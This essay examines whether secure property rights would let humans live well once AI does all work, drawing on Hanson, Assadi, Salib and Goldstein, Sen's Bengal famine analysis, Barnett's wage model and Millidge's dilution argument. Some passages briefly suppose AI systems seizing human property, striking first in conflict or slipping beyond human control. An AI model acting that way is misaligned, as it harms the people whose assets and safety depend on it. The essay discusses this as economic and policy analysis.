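# Would secure property rights be enough for humans to survive among advanced AI systems?

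## The argument that secure property is enough

Many AI researchers expect that machines will one day do almost every kind of work better and more cheaply than people can. Writers have long disagreed about what would keep humans safe among such machines. Most hope that developers can build systems that share people's goals, which the field calls alignment. A smaller group looks to the law, and thinks the machines' goals matter less than whether they keep contracts and leave other people's property alone. They argue that someone whose property is safe can live on it among neighbors with almost any abilities or preferences.

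Critics of this view usually doubt that AI systems would respect property rights. Suppose they would, so that courts, or whatever replaces them, enforce titles and contracts, and nobody loses assets to force, theft or fraud. This assumption, called honored property here, leaves open how much anyone owns, what the assets earn and what food costs. It therefore doesn't settle whether people would survive or, if they did, how well they would live.

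The answer depends on where people's income comes from. Most households today live on wages. Others live partly or wholly on capital income, which is income from owning things, such as dividends, interest, profits and rents. Economists use "rent" to mean payment for the use of a fixed resource, such as land, that production needs and investment cannot make more of. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that capital's share of national income in rich countries has historically moved between 20 and 40 percent, and that roughly 5 percent of income worldwide goes to natural resources. Trammell and Patel also explain why wages have held up so far. Machines need workers to run them, so when the rich accumulate machines, each extra machine earns a little less and each worker earns a little more. They argue that once machines can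 run without workers, this effect will stop, and the share of income going to the owners of capital will rise toward 100 percent.

Humans' income can rise even as their share of total income falls. In an invented example, humans receive all of an economy's income of 100 a year, 65 as wages and 35 from capital. AI systems then take over all the work, and human wages fall to zero. Total income grows tenfold to 1,000, but income from human-owned assets grows only fourfold to 140, and the AI systems collect the other 860. The human share has fallen from 100 percent to 14 percent, while human income has risen from 100 to 140. Economists call a fall in share dilution when it happens because other holdings grow faster. Here dilution does not harm humans as a group. But if the price of food and housing has doubled in the meantime, the 140 buys only what 70 used to buy, and humans are poorer than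 before. A household that had only wages gets nothing in either case.

### Hanson's retirement country

The economist Robin Hanson made the case for law in *Prefer Law to Values*, an October 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want in the future, and most chose weak, short-lived ones of low status. Experts at a workshop that same week mostly accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

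Hanson argues by analogy with emigration. Someone who had to move to another country would want one that paid for their skills, sold good things cheaply and kept predators in check. They would not look for a country full of short, sickly and stupid people, or choose by what its citizens tell pollsters about their values. Hanson applies these tests to robots in two stages. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, since such robots make good trading partners. Later, when people have little skill left to sell, the choice is like picking a country to retire in, and the robots' respect for human property matters most. Hanson thinks it helps if the robots keep the peace among themselves by the same law that they apply to people. He concludes that in such a rich universe, humanity's "retirement income" should buy a "comfortable if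 not central place".

Hanson's analogy depends on assumptions he does not establish. A retiree moving abroad arrives with a pension, and Hanson takes the pension for granted. He lists low prices among the things to look for, but his only reason to expect them in the robot era is that the universe will be vast and rich. He mentions in passing that newcomers are unwelcome when they like the same crowded goods as the natives, such as hiking trails, but he counts this among the weak effects that peace and productivity would usually outweigh. That seems right for hiking trails but is less obvious for land and electricity, which machines would also want in large amounts.

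The LessWrong post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, an early reply to Hanson, granted that differing tastes do no harm when each party only wants things for itself. But it argued that an AI that wanted *people* to have what they enjoy would, in principle, be far better for them than one that only traded with them, especially for those with nothing to trade.

### Assadi and the fear of being next

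In *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last revised in January 2026, Guive Assadi offers a reason why machines much stronger than people would obey the law even without goodwill. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, and he credits Hanson's post as a forerunner. He proposes giving AI systems with lasting goals the right to earn wages, make contracts and own things. They would then have a stake in the security of property in general, and so a reason to leave human property alone.

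He illustrates this with Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal land, he puts at about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because every other owner would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose what they make stop working and investing. He points to Soviet Russia, which nationalized industry without compensation and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In a 2026 interview with Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

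Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, objected that Alaskans produce things. If humans produce nothing, the machines could draw a clear line between the useful and the useless and cut out only the useless, and no useful machine would have to feel threatened. Assadi answered by imagining three grades of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. The A systems may be useful now, but better ones will some day make them obsolete, and they will then live on savings as humans do. They therefore have reason to oppose a rule that the useless may be liquidated. The strongest systems might not fear becoming obsolete themselves, but they could still worry that the weaker ones would strike or demand higher pay.

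The argument is better than it may first appear, but it depends on conditions that Assadi himself names. There must be many AI systems at different levels of ability, and they must develop within the human property system over years. A single system that quickly surpassed everyone else would not need anyone's trust. Assadi puts the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent. He told Filan he guessed that the risk of human extinction or something like it would still be roughly 5 to 10 percent if governments took his advice, and perhaps double that if they did not.

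Even where it works, the fear of being next protects people only against seizure. Seizing a farm alarms every other owner, but buying it at the market price doesn't, and neither does building a factory so good that the human-owned one next door stops making money. An AI system could do both repeatedly without weakening anyone's confidence in property. Assadi's argument gives AI systems a motive to respect people's titles, but not to keep those titles valuable.

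Assadi told Filan that AI systems will come to control most property "kind of regardless of what we do", because they will earn higher wages than people and invest the money. Humans would end up as pure rentiers, living entirely on what they own. He agreed with Filan's description of a world around 2100 in which AI does all the work while humans live off land and company shares. He said humans would own land, the companies that make AI, companies that make other things, and more or less anything else except the AI systems, which would own themselves. He also agreed with Filan's summary that the property rights humans understand would be enough to make them rich by present standards, but he gave no estimate of the income or prices behind that expectation.

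One source of human income in Assadi's scheme looks temporary. Companies would recover the cost of training an AI system by shaping it to hand over its wages willingly, or by keeping a stake in its earnings. But he expects later generations of AI to drift from the values of the early ones, and he wants property law in place for that time. The voluntary payments would presumably shrink just as people came to depend on their other assets.

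The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a similar proposal with a different argument. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review* in 2026, models humans and AI systems as players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by striking first although both would gain from peace. Letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries would allow the two sides to make a long series of small bargains. People might, for instance, supply computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. With these trades available, each side would have more to lose from war than it could win.

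Peace of this kind needs humans to have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein think that they may for longer than many expect. Humans might stay better than AI at some valuable tasks. Failing that, they might keep a comparative advantage, which depends on what a worker gives up by doing one task instead of another. A system whose every hour is worth a fortune elsewhere gains by paying somebody slower to do the low-value jobs. Assadi drops this assumption. In his version the AI systems need not want to hire humans for anything, and he lists this as one of two differences between the proposals. (The other is that Salib and Goldstein take the degree of alignment as given, whereas he thinks that having to pay AI systems would push companies to align them.)

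If Salib and Goldstein are right, people can fall back on wages when their assets do worse than expected. Those wages could be very low, though, because comparative advantage ensures that some trade is worth making but doesn't guarantee the weaker party any minimum earnings from it. If Assadi is right, people would have only their assets to live on.

### Five premises

To get from honored property to the conclusion that people will have enough to live on, a defender of the argument has to add something like the following:

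1. Each person owns something that yields income without work, or has the support of someone who does.
2. That income does not shrink.
3. It buys food, shelter and energy at the prices then ruling.
4. Necessities that nobody owns, such as a tolerable climate, stay available.
5. Owners do not part with what they have.

Secure property rights protect what people own, but they don't guarantee that people own anything. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, having borrowed against future wages. The law also doesn't guarantee that an owner's building will keep finding tenants, or that a hundred dollars in the bank will buy a given amount of rice. If a necessity has no owner, no one has a title to enforce.

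Property law is partly meant to let owners sell, gamble, borrow against and give away what they have. Today a family that squanders its savings can go back to work, but Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy neither the spender nor the heirs could ever recover the loss. Trammell and Patel also suggest that, without redistribution, governments might need to cap how fast people spend, to keep them from using up the assets they and their descendants must live on.

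The list is a little stricter than bare survival requires, since a rich owner's income could shrink for decades and still cover food. A person needs a certain level of real income, whatever share of the world's wealth that is, so a defender of the argument can concede that the human share will dwindle toward nothing and still hold that everyone will have enough to eat. This is the most plausible form of the argument, and Hanson's comfortable place away from the center seems to be a version of it. It still has to explain why a tiny share would provide an adequate income. The usual explanation is that the economy will grow so large that a tiny share is plenty, but whether it is plenty depends on what the owners of the rest want to buy.

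### Is the assumption too strange to grant?

In *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, responds to Trammell and Patel. They had warned that without heavy taxes on capital, nearly everything would end up belonging to whoever was richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs. Thompson thinks it unlikely that AI would become so capable and still be "governed by property laws as commonly understood in 2025". He finds a machine beyond human control more realistic. If abundance did come, he expects people's whole understanding of property to change too.

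Trammell and Patel could reply that they never argue that today's property rights will survive. Their stated aim is to work out what follows if Thomas Piketty's account of inequality holds in an economy that runs on capital alone. In that account, the rich pull ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel even remark that a society that does not care about spreading ownership might as well let the state hold all the capital and share the proceeds equally.

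That answer works better for Trammell and Patel than for Hanson or Assadi. Trammell and Patel are exploring a hypothetical, so they don't need to show that it is likely. Hanson and Assadi offer property as the thing that will keep humans safe, so they have to believe that it will last, and Thompson's doubt counts against that expectation. Whether secure property would be enough remains a question whether or not Thompson is right. Assuming that property stays secure is also the more generous test of Hanson and Assadi's view, because stricter enforcement could not fix any hardship that arises when every title holds.

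Thompson also argues that if AI can do every job, everyone can have everything, so it hardly matters who owns the robots. But the fact that everyone could have everything doesn't mean they will. Robots able to do every job could feed everybody, but if property is honored, they work for whoever owns or pays them, and a person with no income can do neither. The change in attitudes that Thompson expects might solve this problem. Voters who live amid plenty may well decide to tax the owners and support everyone else, and honoring property does not forbid this, since lawful taxation is neither theft nor fraud. In that case, though, people without income would depend on voters' decisions for food, rather than on their own property rights.

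## People who own little besides their labor

Anyone who can work owns their ability to work. The law in most countries protects it by banning forced labor and requiring employers to pay the wages they agreed to, but it rarely determines how much food an hour of work will buy. The argument from secure property assumes that everyone has something besides wages to live on, which is false for a household with no savings, land or shares and nobody to fall back on. Whether such a household can afford to eat depends on wages relative to food prices.

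### How people starve with every title respected

In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) explained how people can starve in a society that upholds property rights. Some people can lack food even when their country has enough, so to find out who goes hungry, he asked what each person could lawfully obtain. For example, a man owns a loaf because he bought it with money from selling a bamboo umbrella, which he owned because he had made it from bamboo on land he inherited from his father.

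Sen used the word entitlement for what a person can obtain through lawful steps like these. The economist S. R. Osmani defined its parts more exactly in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (1993). A person's endowment is everything the person legally owns, including skills, the capacity to work and membership of a community. The entitlement mapping gives the rates at which the endowment can be turned into goods through production, trade or transfers such as unemployment benefit. The entitlement set is every combination of goods the person could obtain. If none of those combinations contains enough food, the person suffers an entitlement failure. A famine occurs when this happens to many people in a community at once. Loot doesn't count as an entitlement, and neither does charity, because nobody has a legal claim to it.

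In Sen's formula, the most food that a person with one thing to sell can get equals the quantity sold times its price, divided by the price of food. Suppose a basket maker sells ten baskets a month at 3 rupees each and rice costs 1 rupee a kilogram, so she can buy 30 kilograms. If rice rises to 4 rupees and baskets stay at 3, the same ten baskets buy only 7.5 kilograms, even though she still has her tools, skill and customers and nobody has cheated her.

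Osmani gives the example of a fisherman who may lose his boat, keep it but catch too little, or have a good catch and find that the price of fish has collapsed relative to the price of rice. Secure property rights would protect him only from having the boat stolen. Sen thought that most recent famines had occurred in societies with law and order, and that the law had sometimes worked against the hungry. In Bengal in 1943, he wrote, people "died in front of well-stocked food shops protected by the state".

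Sen and Osmani were not writing about AI, but applying their work to it is a modest extension, because a person who has only labor to sell can be ruined by a fall in what that labor buys, whether war or automation causes it.

### The Bengal famine

Bengal was then a province of British India. The official Famine Inquiry Commission put the death toll at about 1.5 million, but Sen argued that the Commission's own method gives around three million. The Commission blamed a serious shortage of rice. A cyclone in October 1942 was followed by torrential rain and a fungus disease, and the winter crop, by far the largest of the year, was 17 percent below the average of the previous four years. Japan had also occupied Burma, cutting off Bengal's rice imports from there.

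Sen checked this explanation against the Commission's own figures. He added up the winter crop harvested at the end of 1942, the spring and autumn crops of 1943, and net imports. The total was only about 5 percent below the average of the preceding five years and 13 percent above 1941, when there was no famine. He then corrected the figures in several ways, counting wheat as well as rice and allowing for population growth. Supply per person in 1943 was still about 9 percent above 1941. Without the extra grain that arrived in the last quarter, too late for many of the starving, it was about 7 percent above.

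The wholesale price of rice in Calcutta, by contrast, rose from 13–14 rupees per maund (about 82 pounds) in December 1942 to more than 30 rupees in late May 1943 and 37 rupees by 20 August. To compare this with wages, Sen used the log books of a farm and a dairy in Birbhum district, which recorded the daily pay of unskilled male laborers. His figures imply that a day's pay bought about 2.5 kilograms of rice in December 1941 and about 0.6 kilograms in May 1943. The daily wage had risen by 35 percent, while rice cost more than five times as much. Barbers fared even worse, and by the summer of 1943 a haircut bought less than a fifth of the rice it had bought in December 1941.

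Sen used three surveys of famine victims to see which occupations suffered most. The largest, covering 386 villages, found that 1.3 percent of peasant farmers' and sharecroppers' families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 4.6 percent of farm laborers' families and 9.6 percent of fishermen's families. In a smaller survey of five villages in Faridpur, a district the famine hit hard, 52 percent of laborers' families became destitute, compared with 18 percent of peasants' and sharecroppers' families. The survey described 40 percent of the laborers' families as "wiped off" during 1943, compared with 6 percent among peasants and sharecroppers.

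Landless sharecroppers owned no more than landless laborers did, but they took their pay as a share of the crop, so they had rice to eat when rice was expensive. Laborers received money, at rates that employers had set after decades of fairly stable prices.

Sen thought the harvest was adequate and attributed much of the rise in the price of rice to wartime spending, which the government financed largely by printing money. Soldiers, construction workers and employees of war industries had more to spend and bid up the price of food for people whose pay had not kept up. Farmers and traders then held rice back, hoping to sell it later for more. The government and large employers supplied subsidized food to more than a million employees and their dependants in Calcutta, while people in the countryside paid the market price.

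Trade in Bengal was not fully free. Provinces had banned grain exports to each other, which kept cheaper rice out of Bengal. The authorities had also removed larger boats from a vast area of the river country so that an invading Japanese army couldn't use them. This interfered with fishing, so the fishermen were ruined partly by something close to seizure. The farm laborers are a clearer test of whether secure property is enough, because nobody took anything from them. They were also by far the largest group of the dead.

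Sen's claim about the food supply has drawn persistent criticism. The economist Mohiuddin Alamgir argued that an annual total for the whole province hides a drastic shortfall in many districts between April and October 1943. Sen replied that the famine reached every region, and that differences in purchasing power would themselves move food from poor districts to rich cities. Other critics questioned the harvest figures, which were forecasts based on planted area and expected yield and may not have fully accounted for the cyclone. They also doubted that some hundreds of thousands of well-paid war workers could have multiplied the price of rice for about 60 million people. No one knew how much old rice was in storage at the start of 1943. Sen's figures show a larger supply in 1943 than in 1941, but overstating the 1943 supply by about 8 percent relative to 1941 would be enough to erase the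 difference, and an error of that size is easy to believe with data of this quality.

The evidence that Bengal had a famine without a serious food shortage is weaker than its fame suggests, but the evidence on who suffered is much stronger. It comes from wages, prices and village surveys, which do not depend on knowing the size of the harvest. Even if rice was short, the shortage fell mainly on people who had to buy it with wages. Someone who expects machines to bring plenty can fairly reply that Bengal was poor and at war, so the comparison with AI should rest on the point that a person's access to food depends on what his or her work will exchange for.

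Bengal's landowners still needed laborers, an advantage that workers might not have in an automated economy. Sen notes that the 1943 crop was the largest in Bengal's history. A landowner with capable robots could bring in such a harvest without hiring anyone.

### What happens to wages when machines do everything

Matthew Barnett (2025) examined how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could affect wages in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. By AGI, he means technology that can substitute for human workers in every task, including physical tasks and any new ones people invent. Subsistence is the lowest income a worker can survive on.

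His argument uses a formula from economics textbooks, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ

Y is total output, L is labor, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land, which stands for any fixed resource. A measures the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labor, capital and land together doubles output. Barnett defends that assumption by imagining a second Earth identical to the first, which would surely produce as much as the first. If labor and capital double while land stays the same, output grows but less than doubles.

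In a competitive market, a worker earns roughly what one more worker adds to output, which economists call the marginal product of labor. An employer would lose money by paying more and lose workers to rivals by paying less. In this formula, the marginal product is aY/L, a fixed fraction of output per worker, so wages fall whenever the number of workers grows faster than output.

The third step is to count an AGI as a worker, since by definition it can do whatever a worker does. In an invented example, an economy has 100 human workers and equal quantities of capital and land. The exponents are one half for labor and one quarter each for capital and land, and technology doesn't change. A human needs 2 units of output a year to survive.

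| Case | Output | Wage per worker | Total rent to landowners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 humans, no AI | 1,000 | 5 | 250 |
| Labor 16 times larger, capital and land unchanged | 4,000 | 1.25 | 1,000 |
| Labor and capital both 16 times larger, land unchanged | 8,000 | 2.5 | 2,000 |
| Labor and capital both 256 times larger, land unchanged | 64,000 | 1.25 | 16,000 |

In the second row, AI workers have multiplied before anyone could build more factories for them. Output has quadrupled, and the wage has dropped below what a human needs. Barnett thinks something like this could happen early on, because the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railroad network would be a huge job. In the third row, capital has caught up and the wage has partly recovered. By the last row, the economy is 64 times richer than at the start, but the fixed supply of land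 has pushed the wage down again. Landowners have done very well, and a human who owned a hundredth of the land would collect 160 units a year in rent. A human who owned no land would have a wage of 1.25.

Better technology raises wages. Doubling A would exactly cancel the effect of land in the third row, and quadrupling it would do the same in the last. AGIs could do research in addition to routine work, and Barnett considers it plausible that innovation will keep wages up for many years after they arrive. He doubts it can do so forever, because physics limits productivity. If productivity grew one percent per year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10 to the power of 129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding workers and machines to the same land lowers wages.

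Wages can also fall further than they ever did before the Industrial Revolution. In an economy of humans alone, wages below subsistence kill workers or keep them from raising children, so labor becomes scarcer and pay recovers. AGIs remove this floor because their numbers can keep growing until the wage barely covers the energy an AGI needs, which could cost far less than a person's food.

Barnett guessed there was about a 1 in 3 chance that human wages would crash below subsistence within 20 years, and about a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He stressed that these were forecasts about wages. He wrote that people might live comfortably on investments, government support or charity, and that he was "not arguing that humans will starve to death after AGI".

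The size of the effect depends heavily on land's exponent. In a competitive economy, each exponent in the formula equals that input's share of total income. On Trammell and Patel's figure, natural resources earn only about 5 percent of income, compared with one quarter in the invented example. With an exponent of 0.05 for land, labor and capital could both grow a millionfold and the wage would only halve, so doubling A would make up the loss. On those numbers, land is a remote threat, and the early bottleneck is much more dangerous. If labor's exponent is 0.65 and labor alone grows a thousandfold, the wage falls by about 91 percent.

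The natural resource share may not remain at 5 percent. Trammell and Patel expect it to stay low for a long time, but to climb toward 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. The Cobb-Douglas formula can't represent that change because its exponents are fixed. If the share rises, wages could hold for decades and then drop much faster than the formula implies.

### Why comparative advantage does not help enough

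A common reply is that people will always have work, because comparative advantage makes them worth hiring even if AI systems are better at every task. Barnett accepts the logic but denies that it protects wages. He points out that someone can always find work by accepting a low enough wage, but that wage may not pay for food.

Suppose a person needs an hour for a job that an AI system finishes in one minute, and an hour of the system's time costs as much as 1.2 kilograms of rice. One minute then costs 20 grams of rice, and nobody will pay a person more than that for the hour. Ten hours of work buy 200 grams, or roughly 700 calories, about a third of what an adult needs. Employer and worker both gain from the deal, as the theory of comparative advantage predicts, but the worker starves on that wage.

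If an hour of AI time cost 60 kilograms of rice instead, the same person could earn up to a kilogram an hour and live decently. Salib and Goldstein hope that humans will keep earning by comparative advantage, which requires something like this second case, where AI systems are so busy with valuable work that their time is expensive. This could hold while chips and electricity are scarce. As it gets cheaper for companies to add AI workers, the price of AI time gets closer to the cost of running them.

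The textbook result also measures the gain from trade against what each party could manage alone. A peasant with a field can grow food without trading, so trade can only improve on that. A landless worker who doesn't trade has nothing, and so could gain from trade and still earn too little to live on. Nor can the worker rent a field if an AI system would grow twenty times as much on it and the owner rents to the highest bidder. Barnett describes a distant version of this, in which land across the solar system is worth more for running computers than for growing food, and a person's wages no longer pay for enough to eat.

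### Reasons to expect wages to hold up

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts Trammell and Patel's prediction that AI will cause nearly all income to go to owners of capital. He argues that labor's share can fall to zero only under one of two extreme conditions. Either machines replace people perfectly, leaving no task in which humans have a comparative advantage, or capital keeps growing forever, until the income from it dwarfs a wage that is still positive.

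Albrecht thinks capital is unlikely to grow endlessly, because investors stop adding machines once the return no longer covers wear, obsolescence and what they want for delaying spending. Fast progress makes endless growth harder, since each new generation of chips lowers the value of the last. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return on top, capital can grow endlessly only if new machines keep earning 33 percent a year, however many already exist. Otherwise the build-up stops at some point, with capital taking perhaps 70 or 80 percent of income and workers the rest.

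This argument is about labor's share, but his model also has a consequence for the level of pay. He objects to taxing capital because it would leave fewer machines and so reduce wages. By the same reasoning, more machines raise wages as long as people and machines still complement each other, and most estimates find that they do. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, with the robust finding, at least for the United States, that capital has not been an easy substitute for labor.

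But those estimates come from an economy in which machines needed operators, and Albrecht acknowledges that they describe the present. Trammell and Patel add that if someone can build a machine that fully replaces a worker at some price, a wage that keeps rising will eventually make it profitable to build one.

Labor's share of income can shrink toward zero without wages falling, which favors the optimists. In the simplest model of perfect substitution between machines and people, output is a fixed amount per machine plus a fixed amount per worker. As machines multiply, labor's share shrinks, but an extra worker still adds the same amount, so the wage doesn't change. Albrecht's claim that an extra worker would add nothing under perfect substitution doesn't hold in this model. Trammell and Patel also allow that wages could hold up, saying that people might still work under full automation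 and that "absolute wages may even be very high".

Full automation pushes wages below subsistence only if something else is scarce, such as factories in the early years or land later on. Albrecht mentions land as a reason capital can't grow without bound, which weakens the prediction that labor's share of income will fall to zero. In Barnett's model, the same scarcity lowers wages. Both could be right, since workers might keep a sizable share of total income even if each earns little because there are too many workers for the land.

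Wages might also survive if buyers prefer a human nurse, musician or waiter. Barnett counts this preference, along with laws protecting human jobs, among his reasons for not putting the risk higher. Even a small share of spending could sustain wages. In the earlier example, income grew from 100 to 1,000 and wages began at 65. If buyers spent 7 percent of the 1,000 on human work, wages would be 70. But the jobs would go to the people wealthy customers wanted to hire, and there is no reason to think they would want to hire everyone.

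Barnett estimates about a 2 in 3 chance that wages will stay above subsistence for the first two decades, roughly as long as today's older workers would need them to. For children born now, he puts the chance that wages will stay above subsistence for as long as they need at about 1 in 3. These numbers are guesses, but defenders of secure property rights can hardly promise that wages will always feed people who own nothing but their labor.

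### Who owns anything else

By the end of the year, Barnett had become more optimistic. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that most people will be far better off after full automation even if their wages collapse. They write that most families already own something, such as a home or a retirement account, and that the world will become so rich that small holdings will pay for a comfortable retirement. They concede that people with negligible capital could be left with "dreary lives" and might even starve, but they consider this risk quite small for citizens of rich democracies, where they expect welfare spending to grow. Mechanize, which employs Assadi, published the essay and says it aims to bring this future about as soon as possible.

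According to Trammell and Patel, a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and many others own something but hold no shares in companies. As of 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stocks. The richest tenth of households hold about 93 percent of the publicly traded stock that American households own, and the poorer half hold 1 percent. Private companies, which ordinary savers can seldom buy into, have grown from 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 to 19 percent.

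People in the poorer half keep about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house an unusually bad asset to hold in an age of automation. It contributes nothing to making computers, robots or energy, and the very rich won't compete to own it as they would for a beautiful beach. It also contains little land. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the price is for an aging building and a location near other people, and the location matters less once nobody commutes.

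A house shelters its owner whatever its price, and an owner who has paid off the mortgage owes no rent. In that respect the homeowner resembles the Bengal sharecropper, who could eat his share of the crop without selling it first. But a house does not supply food, and its owner still owes property tax.

How much a small shareholding would help a household depends on how much richer the economy gets. Suppose a household owns $2,000 of shares that pay 4 percent a year, or $80. Barnett and colleagues call a tenfold increase in GDP a very conservative estimate of what full automation could bring. If the payout also rose tenfold, the household would receive $800 a year. A hundredfold rise would raise the payout to $8,000. A household with no shares would receive no payout in either case.

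Debtors could be even worse off, because their debts would remain if the wages they borrowed against disappeared. Secure property rights also protect lenders' claims, so unless bankruptcy law releases these households from their debts, strict enforcement would take whatever small income they find.

Poor countries as a whole face the same problem, because their main resource is labor. Since about 1950 they have on average grown faster than rich countries by importing equipment and techniques for their workers to use. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when machines no longer need workers, leaving each country's income per person roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Natural resources would not necessarily help, because foreigners own much of the developing world's natural wealth, including about half of South Africa's. Barnett and colleagues offer their reassurance to citizens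 of high-income democracies. A laborer in a country with little capital would have few assets to live on, and his government would have few assets to support him with.

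## A shrinking share of a growing economy

People who own land, shares or a business don't have to rely on wages as long as those assets keep producing income. The second premise of the argument from secure property is that this income does not shrink. Several writers on AI expect the human share of wealth to fall almost to nothing, but people's income can rise even as their share falls.

### The arithmetic of dilution

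Let H be the wealth of all humans and W the wealth of everyone, AI systems included. The human share is H/W. Suppose that over a year human wealth grows at the rate h and all wealth grows at the rate w. Then:

new share = old share × (1 + h) / (1 + w)

The rate h is net of spending. If people's assets return 12 percent and they spend 2 percent of their wealth, h is 10 percent. Saved wages raise h, while taxes and bad investments lower it. The human share falls whenever h is smaller than w, but human wealth falls only when h is below zero.

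For example, suppose humans start out owning everything, and their wealth then grows 10 percent a year while total wealth grows 30 percent a year. The human share falls by about 15 percent each year (1.10 / 1.30 ≈ 0.85). After 20 years, humans are about 6.7 times richer, but total wealth is about 190 times larger and humans hold about 3.5 percent of it. After 40 years, they are about 45 times richer and hold about 0.13 percent.

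Piketty worried about the opposite case, in which the wealth of the rich grows faster than the economy. Madsen (2017) tested this on Britain between 1210 and 2013 and found that the return on wealth and the growth rate of the economy were the major forces behind the big swings in inequality. If AI systems can own property, human owners' wealth could grow more slowly than the economy.

In the first year of the example, total wealth goes from 100 to 130 and humans end up with 110. Someone else has acquired the other 20, even though humans owned everything on the first day and nobody stole anything.

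### How newcomers get the rest

One reader of Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* replied that AI systems, rather than the heirs of today's rich, would probably end up owning the capital. The reader relied on an essay by Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who expects humans' share to shrink quickly even if they own all the capital at the outset and the change is peaceful and takes decades.

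Part of his argument is that capital changes form. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. Factories, canals and railways earned more than land and could expand much further, so industrialists who started with little overtook families who started with estates. The most valuable assets in an AI economy might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet, and owning plenty of today's assets doesn't guarantee owning any of those.

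Millidge doubts that investors who can't predict the winners can follow the usual advice and buy a slice of everything through an index fund. Index funds hold large, existing companies, while in a period of upheaval most of the growth comes from firms that are small or haven't been founded yet. Some of these firms never need much outside money, and outsiders can't invest in a company that doesn't sell shares. Early industrialists often borrowed a little, bought one factory or mine, and paid for the next with the profits. Founders of successful websites kept large stakes for a similar reason.

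Millidge also argues that whoever uses capital keeps some of the value it produces. To keep all the gains, human owners would have to charge each borrower exactly what the capital was worth to that borrower. He thinks feudal landlords came close to this. A field's yield was predictable and tenants had nowhere else to go, so landlords could charge nearly everything beyond what tenants needed to live on. A landlord who rented a site to a factory owner didn't know what the factory would earn and had to compete with other landlords, so he got the market rent and the factory owner kept the rest.

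An AI system that could own property would be like the factory owner in the example. If it borrowed 100 from humans at 10 percent and earned 30 percent, it would repay 110 and keep 20. The next year it could invest that 20 along with whatever it borrowed. AI systems that earned wages, as Assadi proposes, could also build up savings.

Millidge points out that even a leak of 1 percent compounds, because each round's newcomers are owners in the next. He guesses that in real economies the existing owners keep less than half of the new value. The size of the leak greatly affects the outcome. The table below keeps total growth at 30 percent a year for 20 years and changes only the share of growth on human-owned wealth that goes to newcomers.

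| Part of the growth that goes to newcomers | Yearly growth of human wealth | Human wealth after 20 years | Human share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 29.7 percent | 181 times larger | 95 percent |
| 50 percent | 15 percent | 16 times larger | 9 percent |
| Two thirds | 10 percent | 6.7 times larger | 3.5 percent |
| 90 percent | 3 percent | 1.8 times larger | 1 percent |

With a leak of 1 percent and growth of 30 percent a year, the human share would take about 300 years to halve, and no economy could grow that fast for that long. Millidge's conclusion therefore depends on a large leak, and he only guesses at its size. He is right that the human share falls faster when the economy grows faster. Even with a leak of two thirds, humans would hold about 68 percent after 20 years if growth were 3 percent a year.

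Human wealth rises in every row, because losing part of the growth can slow the rise but can't reverse it. The owner of a single business can still lose everything to a better competitor, which is a greater danger to them than dilution.

### Would faithful AI systems leak?

Trammell and Patel also expect some kinds of leakage to stop. Today some of the largest new fortunes go to founders and early employees, which keeps existing fortunes from taking all the gains. They say this source of turnover will disappear once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that people own and bequeath, because the gains will go to the owners. In their essay, some humans become far richer than others, but the wealth stays with humans. Millidge imagines AI systems that act for themselves and keep what they earn. The two forecasts differ mainly over whether anyone will own the AI systems.

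A reader of Millidge's essay argued that AI systems working faithfully for human owners could preserve those owners' share of capital, even in competition with AI systems that worked for themselves. The reader compared this to Britain in 1750. If landowners had held a certain percentage of the country's capital, and the same percentage of industrialists and workers had devoted themselves entirely to making landowners rich, the landowners could have kept their share through the Industrial Revolution. Those industrialists would have known what a factory site was worth and would have passed the profit on to the landowners.

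This seems correct about leakage, provided that faithful systems are as capable as the others. But faithful systems would help only people who own them or can afford to hire them. The argument also leaves out spending, since human owners have to live on some of their profits, while a system that works for itself can reinvest nearly all of its profits. Faithful systems would greatly slow the decline of the human share but might not end it.

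Millidge proposes preventing independent AI populations from arising, which is nearly the opposite of Assadi's remedy. He thinks humans would keep control of the economy only if AI systems could not copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human direction.

### Investments closed to small savers

Buying a share of the whole economy is especially hard for people with little money. Private companies hold a growing part of American corporate capital, and new firms often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public. Trammell and Patel think this will probably continue. Companies' value increasingly lies in secret technology, and small savers can't judge what it is worth. A large investor can pay experts to examine the technology, and so will offer more for a stake.

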